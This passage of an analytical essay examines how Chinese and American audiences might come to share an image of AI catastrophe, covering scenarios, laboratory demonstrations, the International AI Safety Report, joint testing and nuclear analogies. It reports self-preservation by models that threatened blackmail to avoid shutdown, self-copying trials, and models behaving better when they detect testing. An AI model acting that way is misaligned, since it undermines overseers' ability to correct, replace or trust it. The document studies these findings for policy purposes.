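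AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) covers 61 Chinese sources on *AI 2027* and three other American essays. It estimates that *AI 2027* probably had more than a million Chinese readers. About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on the essay they described. All four essays are largely about competition between the United States and China, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it (60 per cent of those on *AI 2027*). The study concludes that dialogues between the two countries can now assume that technically minded participants know the Western account of the danger. That seems right, but a neutral summary doesn't show that its author believed the account, let alone that its readers did, and nobody asked the readers what they had thought before.

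The omissions matter for a shared image because the rivalry in *AI 2027* explains why nobody stops. A Chinese reader of the shortened version learns that AI may escape human control, but not that mistrust between two governments let it happen. Mistrust is the part that a scientist dialogue might help reduce. The complete story is hard for a scientist in Beijing to endorse, however, because it includes a democratic revolution in China. Authors from both countries could write a scenario together and leave the blame uncertain, as Jacquelyn Schneider's crisis exercises for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue did.

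Scenarios can change behaviour. In February 2026 the American firm Citrini Research published an imaginary memo dated June 2028, in which AI has destroyed so many office jobs that consumer spending collapses. Share prices of technology and financial companies fell after it appeared, although some investors may have sold only because they expected others to. Chen's *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis* is a parody of the memo in which China comes through unharmed.

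The Chinese and American publics also view AI differently. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites a survey in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents, but fewer than 45 per cent of Americans, considered AI more beneficial than harmful. It adds that in China, where people remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same to outsiders.

### Laboratory demonstrations

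A demonstration has an advantage over a story because witnesses see a real system do something alarming. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an imaginary firm. The models learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut them down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The experimenters had designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for a model to avoid being replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

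Chinese scientists have made demonstrations too. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models that anyone can download, one from the American company Meta and one from the Chinese company Alibaba, could make working copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The researchers presented this as crossing a red line, and the scientists who met in Beijing that March had included self-copying in their list of red lines. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them software for the purpose, and the models did not have to break through another computer's defences.

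Both sides can accept such experiments fairly easily, because the worrying behaviour appears in models from both countries and a sceptic in either can repeat the Fudan trials on the same models. The experiments may also explain why the scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 wrote about present evidence as well as future danger. But those scientists were already worried, so their change of wording is weak evidence that demonstrations persuade people who were not.

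Doubters can always say that a demonstration was artificial. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on LessWrong, suggests designing a demonstration early and asking its intended audience to agree beforehand that, if it succeeded, "something needed to be done". This would make the result harder to explain away and help show whether an official's doubts were about the evidence at all. Chinese negotiators who thought that American warnings were a trap, for example, would probably decline to name any result that would persuade them.

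### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, which China and the United States both attended. Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and about a hundred experts contributed to its first full edition, of January 2025. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the senior advisers. The report sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and reviews the evidence for each.

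The AI report deliberately offers no single picture of catastrophe. Its first edition said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. The scientists at Pugwash in 1957 could at least estimate the harm from fallout in numbers. The AI report has no comparable figure for loss of control and can honestly report only that experts disagree.

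This makes it easy to accept, though also hard to remember. A Chinese scientist can help write it without adopting an American story about China. Governments have supported it less consistently than scientists have. China supported the second edition, in February 2026, but the United States, which had supported the first, did not. There is little sign that either edition changed the mind of a senior official in Washington or Beijing, though it may have given officials who already wanted to act a respectable document to cite.

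### Joint tests with agreed danger signs

Scientists from the two countries could also test AI systems together, after agreeing which results would count as danger signs. They might begin by testing for self-copying. They would decide what tools to give the system, whether to tell it to copy itself, how many attempts to allow and how many successes would require a response. Teams in each country would then run the same test on the same model and compare results.

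The number of attempts can affect whether a team finds a danger. Suppose that a system copies itself in 5 per cent of attempts, and that each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing it happen at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*n*, or about 40 per cent for ten attempts and 95 per cent for sixty. An American team that ran sixty attempts could report a danger that a Chinese team running ten had missed in good faith, and each might then suspect the other of political motives.

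Each side can take part in such a test without believing the other's story or picturing a catastrophe. The American seismologists near the Soviet test site in 1986 worked on similar terms. A table of success rates would be meant for specialists and would not move the public as Hersey's article did.

Access to the models is a bigger difficulty. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, so Americans can test them without permission. Most of the strongest American models are closed, and American officials may not want Chinese scientists looking for their weaknesses, or especially measuring how well they can break into computers. Some models also appear to detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual.

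Little of this has happened between the two countries. The government AI safety institutes that have run joint tests since 2024 belong to a network that includes the United States but not China. Bessent expected the official dialogue to compare testing methods, which would be a start. Campaigners have concentrated on the red lines themselves. In September 2025 a group that included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and several Nobel prizewinners asked governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* notes that their letter does not propose exact rules. Two governments could sign a rule against self-copying AI and then disagree about whether a particular model had broken it.

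### Borrowed nuclear images

Some people who warn about AI borrow their imagery from nuclear war, as the signatories of the one-sentence statement did in May 2023. The Nobel laureates' assembly at Castel Gandolfo took the comparison further in July 2026. According to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026), more than 200 people took part, including 30 laureates and prizewinning organisations, and staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

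Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), opens with the world's failure to escape nuclear fear and describes "an equally dangerous AI race". It closes with the best-known words of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". In between, the laureates warn that AI could leave less time for judgement in a nuclear crisis, put many people out of work, strengthen cyberattacks and spread false information. They ask for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI and say that nobody should let AI improve itself automatically without the means to monitor and halt it. They don't describe what would happen to people if such AI could not be halted.

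Nuclear specialists have an easier time than AI researchers because they can point to specific things a disaster would destroy. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* came out of an earlier meeting, in Chicago in July 2025, between about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* describes how one of the experts, Jeffrey Lewis, stood at an eighth-floor window and pointed out the parts of the skyline that a bomb would destroy.

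The Castel Gandolfo assembly is also weak evidence that Americans and Chinese share an image of catastrophe. In *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, Mares mentions a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences among the delegates, but nobody from a Chinese institution. APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, lists Tong Zhao as a panellist. He is a Chinese expert on nuclear policy, but he works for an American think tank.

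The nuclear comparison also led two groups to rather different policy advice. The day before the assembly opened, Pugwash brought 20 specialists together in Rome. *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* records their view that arms control cannot simply be transferred to AI, which has many uses and is developed mostly by private companies. It recommends rules for weapons and other dangerous applications, and advises against trying to regulate all AI development. Three days later the assembly called for the slowdown. A person could favour both positions, and the workshop report was not a consensus statement.

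Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. Both need scarce physical inputs: enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and advanced chips for a large AI model. But a power station can run on nuclear fuel that is useless for bombs, while the same AI system can help find a medicine or a nerve agent. Inspectors can notice a shipment of centrifuges, whereas a released AI model can spread by download. Klyman and Piliero also count 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

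Klyman and Piliero suggest copying agreements about conduct instead. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and to give notice of some of them, but neither had to give up any ships. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged not to use cyberattacks to steal commercial secrets. Neither agreement needed a new image of catastrophe. Klyman and Piliero still describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and can only hope that AI governance will not require a similar disaster.

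The most vivid of the borrowed images, a computer that launches nuclear missiles, may also draw attention to the wrong risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that such a launch is unlikely soon, but that AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war. The specialists in Rome traced this risk to AI systems that choose what a commander sees, frame the options and shorten the time for thought, which leaves the commander with only nominal control. Biden and Xi's promise in Lima to keep humans in control addresses the popular image but not this problem.

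### Slow disruption instead of sudden attack

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to the usual nuclear comparison in a February 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They trace it to the early Cold War, when people thought mainly of the immediate effects of an attack. They prefer a comparison with nuclear winter, in which one disturbance leads to another in ways that are hard to predict. Their examples in the extract that CISAC reproduces are already happening: AI helps to spread disinformation, social media algorithms deepen political divisions, and mass-produced fake images and recordings weaken people's shared sense of what is real.

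They have a good case about policy. A government that thinks the only possible outcomes are safety and extinction has little reason to bother with reporting rules or safer hospital software, because neither would prevent extinction. If it also believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, it has a strong reason to race. If it expects gradual disruption instead, partial measures look worthwhile. That view also suits Chinese officials better, since they have worried about disinformation and social disorder for years. However, they and the Americans would often disagree about what counts as disinformation.

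But Carl Sagan's threshold for nuclear winter and Vladimir Aleksandrov's public talk of human extinction were all-or-nothing thinking too. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack may also be wrong to picture slow disruption. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, the decisive events could happen very quickly, and that picture would leave people unprepared.

Uncertain cascades at least give scientists from rival states something to investigate together, though the Soviet government did not welcome joint runs of the climate models in the 1980s. A similar study of AI would need records of how models failed inside the companies that built them, but those companies and their governments have reasons to keep such records private.
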